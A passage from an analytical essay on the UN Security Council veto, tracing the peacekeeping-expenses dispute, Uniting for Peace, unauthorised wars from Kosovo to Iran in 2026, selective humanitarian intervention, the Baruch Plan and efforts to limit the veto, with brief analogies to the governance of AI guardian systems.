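In July 1962 the Court ruled by nine votes to five that the costs were expenses of the organisation. It reasoned that the Council's responsibility for peace was "primary" but not exclusive. The "action" reserved to the Council meant coercion, such as fighting an aggressor or imposing sanctions, and the Suez force had entered Egypt with Egypt's consent. The Court added that members could be obliged to pay an expense even if the wrong UN body had authorised it, as long as it served the UN's purposes. The Soviet and French judges were among the five who disagreed.

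The French objection is strong, because the opinion let a two-thirds majority charge a state for an operation the state opposed. But if every member could refuse to pay for decisions it disliked, contributions to the UN's budget would in effect be voluntary. The opinion was only advisory, and although the Assembly accepted it in December 1962, the Soviet Union and France still did not pay.

Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member loses its vote in the Assembly once it owes as much as its contributions for the previous two years. The Soviet Union and several other states had passed that limit when the Assembly met on 1 December 1964, and France passed it a month later. The United States insisted that they lose their votes, and Soviet officials hinted that their country might leave the UN.

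The Assembly avoided finding out by not voting. For almost the whole session it made only decisions that nobody objected to, and it filled vacant seats on the Council through what were officially consultations in the president's office. In February 1965 Albania demanded a vote on whether to return to normal procedure. The Americans let the vote go ahead by treating it as procedural, and the Assembly chose by 97 votes to 2 to continue without voting.

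That August, the new US ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, told the other members that the United States would no longer insist on Article 19 because most of them were unwilling to enforce it. He added that the United States reserved the same right to refuse payment if it ever had strong reasons to. It has since withheld dues several times.

The Soviet Union had lost the vote in the Assembly and the case in court, but it still did not pay. A state with enough money and influence could use nonpayment as a second veto after a decision had passed. The backer of an AI guardian would have a similar power if it could stop paying for the guardian's computers whenever it disliked a joint decision. After the payment crisis, control of peacekeeping moved back to the Council, which created another buffer force between Egypt and Israel in 1973 and has created every large peacekeeping force since.

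### Whether the Assembly still needs the procedure

Johnson, a former UN legal official, argues that Uniting for Peace is now almost unnecessary. Its sponsors wanted to solve three problems, and he thinks two have disappeared. The first was that the Assembly sat only from September to December, so it could be out of session when a crisis began. It now stays in session all year. The second was Article 12 of the Charter, which bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute while the Council is dealing with it. But the two bodies have worked on the same crises for decades, and in 2004 the International Court of Justice accepted this practice as consistent with the Charter.

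The remaining problem was whether the Assembly had the authority to recommend collective measures. Johnson shows that it has recommended them without the Uniting for Peace procedure, both before and after 1950. In 1946 it asked members to recall their ambassadors from Franco's Spain. In 1986, at a regular session, it asked states to tighten an oil embargo on South Africa. Gaston and colleagues' figures support this, since the Assembly used emergency special sessions for only 18 of the 46 conflicts they include.

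Johnson argues that the Assembly can lawfully recommend armed force only to help a state defend itself against an armed attack, which other states may do anyway. In his view, a recommendation to invade a country to stop a genocide would not exempt the invaders from the Charter's ban on the use of force. *He Got It Almost Right* (2014), a reply to his article, puts more weight on the risk an intervention carries in the particular circumstances, especially if its purpose is humanitarian. Johnson's position is closer to the text of the Charter, but it leaves the Assembly only measures short of force to help people whose own government is killing them.

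He recommends inventing more of those measures, and the Assembly did so two years later. The 2014 veto had kept the war in Syria out of the International Criminal Court. On 21 December 2016, the Assembly voted 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to create a body that would collect and preserve evidence of serious crimes in Syria and prepare files for prosecutors. Liechtenstein and Qatar led the effort, using a regular session without invoking Uniting for Peace.

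Russia called the new body illegal, arguing that the Assembly could not grant prosecutors' powers it did not have. But the body can't charge, arrest or try anyone, which makes the objection weaker than it sounds. It gathers material and shares it with courts that can, and it has answered hundreds of requests from national investigators. It had no access to Syria until Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. Russia could not end its mandate by vetoing its renewal, as it had done with the Council's chemical weapons investigators.

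Scharf argues in *Power Shift* (2023) that the Syrian evidence body and the emergency session on Ukraine moved power from the Council to the Assembly. He also notes that in 2022 the Council and the Assembly used Uniting for Peace together for the first time in three decades. Johnson's legal argument does not capture the effects of this joint action. A referral shows that at least nine Council members want the matter to continue despite the veto, and an emergency session attracts more attention than a regular one. Member states evidently see some use in the procedure, because the Assembly committed in September 2025 to keep using it, according to Security Council Report.

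The General Assembly had the authority to act after the Hormuz veto of April 2026, but it adopted no resolution. It held the debate that now normally follows a veto, and its president, Annalena Baerbock, invited members to propose resolutions. Many speakers complained of a "missed opportunity", which Gaston suggests may have been the Assembly's as well as the Council's.

The end of the Western Sahara mission raised the question again. The Assembly debated Russia's veto on 10 and 11 November 2026, and a week later Gaston argued in *Beyond the Veto* that the Assembly could use its own powers to continue the mission's monitoring. One precedent is the Congo in 1960, when the Assembly kept a mission going although the Council could not agree. But in Western Sahara the Assembly would need two thirds of the votes, money that the UN is short of, and the consent of Morocco, which saw the mission's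 end as an opportunity. Without Morocco's consent, observers might still return to the territory east of the wall, where the Polisario would probably welcome them, but they could watch only one side of the ceasefire.

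## Acting without the Council, and choosing which crises to act on

The General Assembly can recommend force and the Security Council can authorise it, but a state with a strong enough army can go to war without asking either. Permanent members did so in 1999, 2003 and 2026. In other crises, no state wanted to fight, and the Council sent peacekeepers to some populations but sent nothing to others in comparable danger. This pattern is known as selective action.

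According to *Just War or Just Peace?* (Chesterman, 2000), the UN Charter plainly prohibits force except in self-defence or enforcement by the Council. But the legal scholar Thomas Franck points out that this ban was half of a bargain. States gave up force, and in return the Charter promised them an effective system of collective protection, which never came. Some governments conclude that they may act when the Council fails to, but each of them then decides for itself when the Council has failed.

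### Kosovo, 1999

In 1998 Serbian forces fighting an ethnic Albanian insurgency in Kosovo, then a province of Serbia, drove more than 200,000 people from their homes. The Council imposed an arms embargo on Yugoslavia, which included Serbia, and later demanded a ceasefire. Russia made clear that it would veto any resolution authorizing force, and China was also opposed, so the NATO countries never put one to a vote.

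NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999. Britain argued that force was lawful as an exceptional measure to prevent a humanitarian catastrophe. Most of its allies avoided claiming a general right to intervene, perhaps because other states could have claimed it too. Instead, they pointed out that the Council had called the situation a threat to peace.

Two days into the bombing, Russia asked the Council to demand a halt. Only China and Namibia voted with Russia, and twelve members voted against. NATO's supporters took this as a sign of approval. The vote was a political success for NATO, but the Council's refusal to condemn the bombing did not authorise it. The three NATO countries with permanent seats could also have vetoed the Russian draft if it had won nine votes.

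Yugoslavia gave in after 78 days. By then its forces had expelled more than 800,000 Albanians from Kosovo, most of them after the bombing started, and NATO's bombs had killed about 500 civilians. The Council then adopted resolution 1244, which authorized the NATO-led force in Kosovo, though it had never authorized the air war. Nearly all the refugees soon returned, while many Serbs and Roma fled reprisals. An independent international commission concluded in 2000 that the intervention had been illegal but legitimate. That verdict assumes that Yugoslavia would have carried out mass expulsions even without the bombing, which is plausible given the events of 1998 but impossible to check.

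### Iraq, 2003

The United States and Britain tried much harder to get the Council's approval for invading Iraq. In November 2002 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1441, which found Iraq in "material breach" of its obligation to disarm. The resolution gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply and warned of "serious consequences". In February 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a second resolution, which would have declared that Iraq had missed that opportunity.

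President Jacques Chirac said on 10 March 2003 that France would vote against the second resolution whatever the circumstances, and Russia also threatened a veto. A week later the sponsors withdrew the draft, and the British government blamed France. However, only the three sponsors and Bulgaria clearly supported the draft. It needed the votes of five of the six elected members who remained uncommitted despite intense lobbying, so it might well have failed even without a veto.

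The invasion began on 20 March. Its main legal justification was that the Council had already authorised it. Resolution 678 of 1990 had allowed states to use force to free Kuwait and restore peace in the region, and a 1991 resolution had made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq's disarmament. The American and British governments argued that Iraq's breach of that condition revived the 1990 permission. This argument was weak because it let two members decide on the Council's behalf that a twelve-year-old permission still applied, after they had failed to persuade the Council to say so. The American ambassador had also assured the other members, when the Council adopted resolution 1441, that the resolution contained no hidden trigger for war.

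The invaders found no stocks of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The war and the violence that followed killed more than 100,000 civilians. In May 2003 the Council recognised the United States and Britain as occupying powers, without approving the invasion. In 2004 Secretary-General Kofi Annan called the war illegal.

The threatened vetoes didn't prevent the 2003 war, but the lack of approval probably made it more expensive for the United States. Allies had paid about $54 billion of the roughly $61 billion cost of the authorised war in 1991, whereas American taxpayers bore most of the cost in 2003. Part of the difference arose because Iraq's invasion of Kuwait had alarmed states that saw no similar danger in 2003. In Voeten's model of bargaining with a power that can act alone, this kind of burden gives the other members some influence.

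### The strikes on Iran, 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 without seeking the Council's permission, which they would not have got, so nobody had to threaten a veto. China's deputy ambassador, Sun Lei, later complained to the General Assembly of two rounds of American strikes "in the midst of negotiations", according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

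The United States had already bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, telling the Council that it was acting in the collective self-defence of Israel. Self-defence was also the only ground the Charter left open for the attack in 2026. Article 51 allows it "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend this to an attack that is about to happen, but few would extend it to a weapon the other side might build later. A strike in self-defence is also harder to justify while talks continue, since necessity requires that peaceful means have run out.

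In March the Council condemned Iran's retaliation against its neighbours but not the strikes that had started the war. As with Kosovo, the state that had acted without the Council's approval could have vetoed any resolution against it but did not need to.

A veto gives its holder more control over the Council's approval than over a rival's army. A backer that controlled both an AI guardian and the computers it ran on could act alone in much the same way. Its rivals could object, but they could not make a joint decision against it.

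Governments can also cite earlier unauthorised wars to justify new ones. When Vladimir Putin announced the invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, he complained about Western military action in Yugoslavia, Iraq, Libya and Syria. He would probably have invaded without these examples, but they made it easier for him to tell other governments that the West applied the Charter only to its opponents.

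### Libya and the vetoes on Syria

Libya was on Putin's list even though the Council had authorised the intervention there. In February 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's forces began shooting protesters, and by mid-March they were approaching Benghazi, the centre of the revolt. Gaddafi promised to show its defenders no mercy. On 17 March the Council adopted resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining. The resolution authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but ruled out an occupation force.

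Russia and China had less reason to resist intervention in Libya than they later had over Syria. Martin Binder explains in *Why Does UN Humanitarian Intervention Remain Selective?* (2017) that Gaddafi had alienated nearly all his Arab and African allies and had no partner on the Council willing to block action. European governments also feared that hundreds of thousands of refugees would cross the Mediterranean.

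Western air strikes stopped the advance on Benghazi within days. NATO then kept bombing for seven months, attacking government forces well beyond the cities they had threatened. In April, the American, British and French leaders wrote that Libya could have no future with Gaddafi in power. France dropped weapons to the rebels despite the Council's arms embargo. In October, NATO aircraft hit a convoy carrying Gaddafi as he fled, and rebels caught and killed him.

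NATO governments replied that civilians would remain in danger as long as Gaddafi ruled, and resolution 1973 set no end date and did not define when the mission would be complete. But a mandate to protect civilians does not obviously include helping one side win a civil war. In 2016 a British parliamentary committee concluded that the operation had drifted into regime change and that the government had overestimated the threat to civilians. The states that had abstained could not stop this drift, because the United States, Britain and France could each use a reverse veto to keep the authorisation in force.

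On 4 October 2011, Russia and China vetoed the first draft resolution on Syria. It condemned the government's repression and mentioned possible sanctions, but did not authorise force. Russia's ambassador said the Council could not consider Syria separately from the Libyan experience.

The behaviour of other states suggests that the grievance was real. South Africa had voted for resolution 1973 and had no ally to protect in Damascus, yet it abstained on the Syrian draft and complained that NATO had abused the earlier mandate. India and Brazil abstained as well. The next month Brazil proposed that the Council monitor how states carried out any future authorisation to protect civilians. (The idea, called "responsibility while protecting", attracted interest but produced no new rule.)

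But in February 2012 India and South Africa voted for a second draft on Syria, which stated that it authorised no military action. That assurance satisfied them but not Russia and China, which cast the only two votes against. Russia objected that the draft still aimed to remove Assad, and the draft did endorse an Arab League plan under which he would have handed power to his deputy. So Russia had some basis for its objection, though it feared losing an ally rather than another NATO air war.

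Russia and China had also vetoed drafts about repression in Myanmar and Zimbabwe in 2007 and 2008, before anyone could cite Libya. The Libyan war probably made the first Syrian veto easier to cast, because it led several elected members to withhold support from the sponsors. The war explains little about the later vetoes, which included votes against aid deliveries and chemical weapons investigators. Russia would very likely have protected Assad in any case.

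### Rwanda and the absence of a veto

When the United States vetoed a ceasefire resolution on Gaza in September 2025, Algeria's ambassador said that the Council had already failed twice to prevent genocide, in Rwanda in 1994 and in Bosnia in 1995, TRT World reported. The comparison is fair as a judgement on the Council, but no veto caused either of the earlier failures. The UN had peacekeepers in both countries when the massacres began.

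About 2,500 UN peacekeepers were in Rwanda to help carry out a peace agreement between the Hutu-led government and Tutsi rebels. On 6 April 1994 someone shot down the president's plane. Hutu extremists took control and began killing Tutsi and moderate Hutu. The next day soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers. Belgium withdrew its troops and urged other countries to do the same.

On 21 April the Council voted unanimously to cut the force to 270. The United States had lost eighteen soldiers in one battle in Somalia six months earlier and did not want to join another African war. American officials avoided calling the killings genocide because the word might have created pressure to intervene. The killers murdered some 800,000 people over about a hundred days.

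The threat of a veto may have had some influence, because Nigeria had argued for a stronger force and knew that the United States opposed it. But the threat is a poor explanation for the whole failure, because governments did not send the troops even after the Council reversed itself on 17 May and approved 5,500. Two months later the force had only about 550.

States with suitable armies could have acted sooner. In the first days of the killing, French and Belgian soldiers flew in, evacuated foreigners and left. In June the Council authorised a French operation, and France had troops in Rwanda within about a day. By then most of the victims were dead. A larger early intervention still might not have saved most of them. The political scientist Alan Kuperman estimated that an American force sent once the genocide was evident could have saved only about a quarter of the Tutsi who died, because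 the killing was so fast. But Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who commanded the peacekeepers, thought that 5,000 well-equipped soldiers could have stopped much of the killing if they had come at the start.

The failures over Syria and Rwanda therefore need different remedies. Over Syria, most Council members repeatedly voted for measures that one or two states blocked, so a different voting rule would have changed the decisions, though not necessarily the war. Over Rwanda, almost no state was willing to risk sending soldiers, and abolishing the veto would not have changed that. With AI guardians too, a majority vote could permit a rescue but could not make a backer carry out a risky or expensive one for people it cared little about.

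### Which wars get peacekeepers

The Council's permanent members must at least acquiesce to every mission. The claim that the Council acts where they have interests is therefore close to true by definition, as Michael Gilligan and Stephen Stedman point out in *Where Do the Peacekeepers Go?* (2003). They ask instead in which wars the permanent members allow a mission.

Gilligan and Stedman examined 60 civil wars that began after 1988 or were still being fought then. The UN sent missions to 19 of them, compared with four missions for 63 civil wars during the Cold War. They used survival analysis, which estimates the chance that a mission arrives in a given year if none has arrived before. This method uses the timing of each mission and allows for wars that ended before the UN might have stepped in.

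The number of deaths was the most consistent predictor of whether a mission was sent. In a typical African war after the Cold War, with 182,000 dead and a government army of 246,000, the estimated chance of a mission in the tenth year was about 1%. With about 630,000 more deaths, it rose to almost 50%. The size of the army had an even larger effect. If the government had only 100,000 soldiers, a mission by the ninth year was almost certain.

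Gilligan and Stedman found no sign that the UN favoured former colonies of the permanent members or countries rich in raw materials. They did find large differences between regions. To illustrate them, they took the war in Cambodia, which had lasted thirteen years when the UN intervened, and changed one fact at a time:

| The Cambodian war | Predicted years until a UN mission |
|---|---|
| As it happened | 13.1 |
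| With one million deaths instead of three million | 130 |
| If it had been in Africa | 0.8 |
| If it had been in Europe | about 0.3 |
| If it had been in Latin America | about 0.25 |
| If it had begun after the Cold War | 3.7 |

These predictions are too precise for the evidence behind them. Only one of the 19 missions, the one to Cambodia, went to Asia, so the close match in the first row is less impressive than it looks. The general direction is more believable. Asian governments may have been better able to refuse a mission or less willing to accept any interference, but a preference for conflicts closer to Western capitals could also explain why Europe did better than Africa.

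Studies of other kinds of crisis also find that severity matters. *Following the Flag or Following the Charter?* (Beardsley and Schmidt 2012) compares how well two factors explain the UN's actions in more than 270 international crises between 1945 and 2002: the danger a crisis posed to peace, and the permanent members' private interests, meaning those unrelated to the UN's purposes or in conflict with them. A crisis's severity and potential to escalate predicted the UN's involvement significantly better than those interests did. This counts against the most cynical view of the Council. However, the study covered crises between states, and most recent mass killing has happened within states.

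Binder's *Paths to intervention* (2015) looks for combinations of causes behind the Council's responses to 31 internal humanitarian crises from 1991 to 2004, all at least about as severe as Kosovo's. Binder scored each crisis from 0 to 1 on five conditions: the extent of the suffering, the effects on neighbouring countries, the state's power to resist, earlier involvement by international institutions, and media attention. He also scored the Council's response, from 0 for no action to 1 for military intervention. Aid, observers and traditional peacekeeping fell between 0 and 0.64, sanctions scored 0.64, and peacekeepers with a mandate to fight scored 0.8. He then used fuzzy-set analysis to find which combinations of conditions regularly went with sanctions or a stronger response.

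Two combinations of conditions led to strong UN responses. Both included great suffering and substantial earlier involvement, which gives the UN an investment to protect. The third condition was serious harm to neighbouring countries in one combination and a state too weak to resist in the other. The two combinations account for 11 of the 13 strong responses. Media attention made no consistent difference to whether the response was strong.

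A state's power to resist was part of every major explanation for weak responses. Binder counts a state as able to resist if it has a large army, a powerful ally or a place in a great power's sphere of influence. By his scores, the Council took strong action in 11 of the 15 crises where the state could not resist much, but in only 2 of the 16 where it could. The 14 where the state could resist and the Council did not take strong action include Russia's wars in Chechnya and Turkey's war with Kurdish rebels. The measure combines the risk of fighting a strong army with the protection of an ally on the Council, so we cannot use it to work out how much of the gap comes from the veto.

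The scores also don't account for delay. Rwanda gets a 1, the highest score, presumably because of the French operation in June 1994. By this measure, the Council responded to the genocide as strongly as it could have. Gilligan and Stedman's method at least measures how long people waited for an intervention, although it would also count the small force already in Rwanda as one.

More recent research looks at the earlier step of choosing which wars to discuss. Between 1989 and 2019 the Council took up conflicts in Sudan 244 times, but never the civil war in Sri Lanka, which was as long and as deadly. *Selective attention*, a study of the Council's deliberations over the same thirty years, again finds that wars with many deaths are more likely to be discussed. Surprisingly, it also finds that the Council is more likely to take up a conflict when its members' interests diverge. Binder and Golub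 (2020), in *Civil conflict and agenda-setting speed in the United Nations Security Council*, likewise find that the permanent members' interests influence, but do not determine, how quickly a war reaches the agenda.

This fits the voting rules, because nobody can veto the agenda. A government that expects a rival to block any resolution can still use a meeting to embarrass that rival. Syria came up at dozens of meetings, so a place on the agenda is weak evidence of protection.

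### The case for selectivity

Adam Roberts and Dominik Zaum defend some of this unevenness in *Selective Security* (2008). They argue that the Charter never set up a system of collective security in which every victim could count on help. The veto and the Council's freedom to decide what threatens the peace made selectivity part of the design. As Binder summarises their position, selectivity keeps the UN from taking on more than it can manage, helps the great powers continue to cooperate, and keeps the UN out of ill-conceived operations.

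Unequal treatment can result from a sensible policy. Forcing peacekeepers into Chechnya would have risked war with a nuclear power and probably helped no one there. The UN also has limited money and depends on governments for soldiers. If it sends them where they can achieve most, it will often choose weaker states, which is roughly what Gilligan and Stedman found.

Roberts and Zaum give a better reason for the Council to have discretion than for the way it has used it. Their defence can be made to fit almost any decision after the fact. American officials could say that withdrawing from Rwanda avoided an ill-conceived operation, and cite Somalia as evidence. A policy of intervening only where help would work should also lead to similar decisions about similar wars, but Gilligan and Stedman find regional differences even after accounting for deaths and the size of the army. Binder cites critics,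 including Noam Chomsky, who argue that such differences damage the legitimacy of the interventions that do take place.

### What inaction costs

How much the absence of peacekeepers matters depends on how well peacekeeping works. This is difficult to measure because the UN does not send peacekeepers to wars at random. In *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (2004), Virginia Page Fortna therefore first examined where peacekeepers go, then accounted for how hard peace would be to keep in each place. She found that peace after a civil war lasts longer when peacekeepers are present. But Beardsley and Gleditsch cite studies in which peacekeeping did little to improve human rights, shorten periods of violence or reduce rebels' attacks on civilians.

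The most ambitious estimate comes from *Evaluating the Conflict-Reducing Effect of UN Peacekeeping Operations* (Hegre, Hultman and Mokleiv Nygård, 2019). The paper models how missions affect the chance that an internal conflict starts, escalates, continues or returns, and simulates the years from 2001 to 2013 under different UN policies. In the most generous scenario, the UN spends $200 billion on missions with strong mandates. Compared with no peacekeeping, this reduces major armed conflict by up to two thirds and saves 150,000 lives.

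That works out at $1.3 million for each life, or about $15 billion a year, which was roughly twice what the UN was spending on peacekeeping by 2013. The authors call peacekeeping clearly cost-effective, and it is cheap compared with what governments spend on fighting wars.

But the UN did send many missions in those years, so the Council's failure to do more must have led to fewer than 150,000 deaths. The right figure is the difference between deaths in the generous scenario and actual deaths. On the other hand, the estimate stops in 2013, before most of the deaths in the Syrian war.

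A more serious problem is that the simulation sends missions to some states unlike those where peacekeeping has been tried. *U.N. Peacekeeping Really Can Be Effective. Here’s How We Tabulated This*, a research summary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), predicts that robust missions could have contained four or five of the six major wars of 2013, which were in Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Iraq, Nigeria, Syria and Pakistan. But the model estimates the effects of peacekeeping from countries that actually received it, and these were mostly weaker states. Pakistan has one of the world's largest armies. There is little reason to assume that a mission there would work as it did in Liberia, or that Pakistan would let one in. Villa notes that peacekeepers need the host government's consent, which it can withdraw at any time.

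Selection can also bias a simple comparison against peacekeeping if, as Fortna's work suggests, the UN tends to send peacekeepers to the hardest cases. The Council can also help without sending troops, which a count of missions would not show. *Resolving Civil Wars before They Start* (2015) finds that Council actions reduce the chance that a dispute over self-determination will turn into a civil war.

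The research supports the view that more peacekeeping would have saved many lives, probably tens of thousands over a decade, but it doesn't support an exact number. It gives even less support for blaming the deaths on vetoes. Of the six wars of 2013, only the war in Syria had led to vetoes. Congo already had one of the UN's largest missions, and a NATO-led force was in Afghanistan with the Council's approval. In Iraq, Nigeria and Pakistan, nobody had put a peacekeeping force to a vote.

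## What the veto may have prevented, and attempts to limit it

The veto may also have saved lives, if it kept the UN out of a war between great powers. Nobody can count the victims of a war that did not happen, so this defence is harder to test than the complaint that the veto blocks help. Anyone who wants to limit the veto, as states have been trying to do since 1946, still has to answer this defence.

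### The case for the veto

The veto gave the great powers a reason to stay in the UN as well as to join it. Japan, Germany and Italy left the League of Nations in the 1930s, but no permanent member has left the UN. According to the legal scholar Richard Falk, Roosevelt believed the UN would do better than the League if it allowed some great-power rivalry inside the organisation. The Soviet Union boycotted the Council in 1950 and so could not veto its support for South Korea. It never repeated the boycott.

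The United States came to a similar view of China. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 6 Theory in Practice case studies*, President Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger had decided by 1971 that they would rather have the communist government in Beijing in the UN, even though its seat came with a veto.

In *The Management of Power in the Changing United Nations* (1961), the political scientist Inis Claude saw managing power between states as the central problem of his time. He regarded the veto as a safety valve, reasoning that when the great powers are sharply divided, a Council that cannot act is less dangerous than one a majority can turn against a great power.

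Without the veto, the Council could have ordered sanctions against the Soviet Union, and every UN member, including the Soviet Union's neighbours, would have had a legal duty to impose them. If the sanctions failed, the Council would have had to back down or authorise force. Perlego's *Collective Security*, a textbook chapter, argues that such enforcement could start the kind of major war that the UN exists to prevent. By Claude's reasoning, it is a strength that the UN's structure makes it impossible for the Council to authorise military action against a permanent member, even one that has broken the Charter's ban on force (Johnstone 2024).

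Russia also argues that the veto forces members to compromise. Security Council Report quotes Russia's representative telling the General Assembly in July 2022 that vetoes are often "the consequence of a tactical struggle in the Council". On this view, a sponsor that calls a vote on a text it knows Russia will veto is choosing to embarrass Russia instead of continuing to negotiate.

The dispute behind that speech partly supports him. On 8 July Russia had vetoed a draft that would have kept UN aid crossing from Turkey into Syria for up to a year. Four days later the Council agreed on six months, and Denmark gave some of the credit to the elected members, who had pressed for a deal. But six months was what Russia had wanted, and the United States, Britain and France abstained. A veto pushes everyone towards compromise only if everyone dislikes what happens without an agreement. In this case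 the deliveries would have ended, which Russia could accept more easily than the sponsors could.

### Nuclear weapons and other explanations for the peace

The permanent members have avoided open war with one another for decades, but the veto is only one possible reason. The United States, Britain and France are allies, so three of the ten pairs among the five are allies. All five also have nuclear weapons, so comparing them with one another cannot separate the effect of the veto from that of the weapons.

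The Korean War is the closest we have to a test of the Council without a veto. While the Soviet Union was absent, the Council backed a war against a Soviet ally, and by the end of 1950 American and British troops were fighting Chinese troops. This looks like the danger Claude had in mind. However, President Truman had ordered American aircraft and ships into action before the Council recommended military help. A Soviet veto would have deprived the Americans of the UN flag but probably would not have kept them out of the war.

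The October 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours offers better evidence that the veto can act as a safety valve. Egypt asked for American and Soviet troops to enforce a ceasefire. The Soviet Union threatened to send its own, and the United States put its nuclear forces on alert. Washington was ready to veto a joint force because it did not want soldiers from both superpowers in the same war zone. The Council instead created a force with no troops from the permanent members. A Brookings analysis argues for reviving this older role of the Council as a place where hostile great powers can meet and find a way to back down.

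Nuclear deterrence explains more of the record than the veto does. In 2022 NATO governments refused to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine because they feared war with a nuclear power, and they would have feared it even if Russia had no veto. But deterrence does not prevent all fighting. India and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons but no veto, fought in 1999 and again in 2025. Those conflicts stayed limited, and the two countries have a disputed border that most pairs of permanent members lack, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the veto helps prevent war.

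Mutual nuclear deterrence also cannot explain why the United States and the Soviet Union did not go to war before August 1949, when only the United States had the bomb. Several American generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build one. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines why the United States did not. The public was tired of war, officials overestimated the American lead and knew little about the Soviet programme, and many thought diplomacy and alliances could contain Soviet expansion. All these reasons would have applied without a veto.

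The safety valve argument also applies to few of the vetoes that states have cast. None of the 50 proposals vetoed since the start of 2011 would have authorised force against a permanent member. Defenders could reply that nobody drafts such a resolution because a veto is certain. But the General Assembly can recommend force under Uniting for Peace, and apart from backing the war already under way in Korea, it has never done so against a great power. Most states appear to fear such a war whether or not a veto could block it.

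The veto's effect on membership is therefore easier to defend than its effect on peace. The veto probably helped keep the great powers talking in one place, which mattered in 1973. That is a reason to be careful about abolishing it, but not a justification for vetoing aid convoys or chemical weapons investigators.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed removing the veto over the control of atomic energy. Its representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented the plan on 14 June. He told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005).

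Baruch had adapted an earlier American plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had helped write. The report proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous atomic plant. The plants would be spread among several countries so that no state would be left with all of them if the scheme collapsed. Los Alamos National Laboratory, where Oppenheimer's team had designed the bomb, says the report relied more on transparency and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

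Zaidi and Dafoe explain that Baruch's version added swift penalties for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and that no state could use its Security Council veto to escape them. It also called for a survey of Soviet atomic resources at the start, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. The Americans could therefore learn what the Soviet Union had and then abandon the process, which Zaidi and Dafoe describe as a hidden American veto.

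The Soviet Union had several reasons to refuse. Inspectors could identify targets for an American attack, and opening the country to foreigners could threaten the regime. The United States and its friends also had a majority in the UN, and without the veto they could find the Soviet Union guilty of a violation and approve an attack on it. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, predicted that any controlling body would "in reality, probably" be American. The United States risked much less by giving up its veto because it could expect to win the votes.

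Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed a different sequence, in which states would destroy their atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would still apply. His proposal was no more realistic than Baruch's, because it required the United States to disarm first and trust the Soviet Union to police itself.

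Some American critics thought Baruch was wasting his effort on the veto. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, pointed out that if a state broke the treaty, a veto could not stop the others from responding however they liked, including by going to war. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto was strategically irrelevant. It could not physically prevent states from fighting, but UN approval still had some value, as the American effort to obtain it before invading Iraq in 2003 suggests.

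In December 1946 the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, so the abstentions had the effect of a veto. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recounts how the talks dragged on until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

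Keeping the veto would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan had too many other problems. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb, and many American officials wanted to keep theirs. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have seemed threatening to the Soviet Union.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that rivals would be similarly suspicious of an AI agreement that preserved one country's lead.

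### The duty to abstain

The Charter limits the veto by requiring parties to a dispute to abstain, but members soon stopped following this rule. Security Council Report notes eight cases in which members observed it between 1946 and 1951, four by India, three by Britain and one by Egypt. The legal scholar Enrico Milano counts sixteen cases between 1952 and 1990 in which members ignored it.

Argentina cited the rule in June 1960, when the Council considered Israel's abduction of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from Argentine territory. Britain stayed out of a vote on Southern Rhodesia in 1980 but did not cite the rule as its reason. Since then, compliance has been extremely rare.

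The wording makes the rule easy to avoid. The Charter doesn't define a "party to a dispute", and some lawyers distinguish a dispute from a "situation", to which the duty might not apply. A member can also claim that a resolution falls under Chapter VII, where parties can still vote. Sponsors could rule out that claim by citing Chapter VI in their drafts, but they rarely do.

No Council member objected when Russia voted on its own annexation of Crimea in March 2014. Security Council Report suggests that the other permanent members may have feared losing their own votes in later disputes. After Russia's veto of 25 February 2022, Norway said that Russia should have abstained in the spirit of the Charter. In 2024 UN members called for full adherence to the rule on abstention in the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on reforming the UN. But at a Council debate in November 2025, only states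 without a seat on the Council raised the matter.

Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2026) describes an attempt to revive the rule. On 27 March 2026 Liechtenstein and thirteen other states circulated a draft General Assembly resolution that would define "party to a dispute" and ask Council members to apply the definition. The Assembly can't make them apply it, but a definition would make it harder for them to claim that the rule is unclear.

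Even strict observance would affect few vetoes, because most vetoes in recent years have protected allies. The United States, for example, supplied Israel with weapons but was not clearly a party to the war in Gaza. Strict observance could have stopped Russia from vetoing some of the drafts on Ukraine, at least those about peaceful settlement, but the resolutions would still have needed enforcement. If Russia had abstained in February 2022, the demand for its withdrawal would have had the votes to pass, but Russia ignored the same demand from the General Assembly five days later.

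### Promises not to veto

After the Kosovo war of 1999, France began to consider a narrower limit, under which the permanent members would keep the veto but promise not to use it to block action against atrocities. Jeangène Vilmer (2018), in *The Responsibility Not to Veto*, traces the idea to planners in the French foreign ministry. In November 1999 they suggested that France and Britain write a joint declaration and put it to the other three permanent members. They hoped to start a debate and to make clear that France was not the one obstructing the Council.

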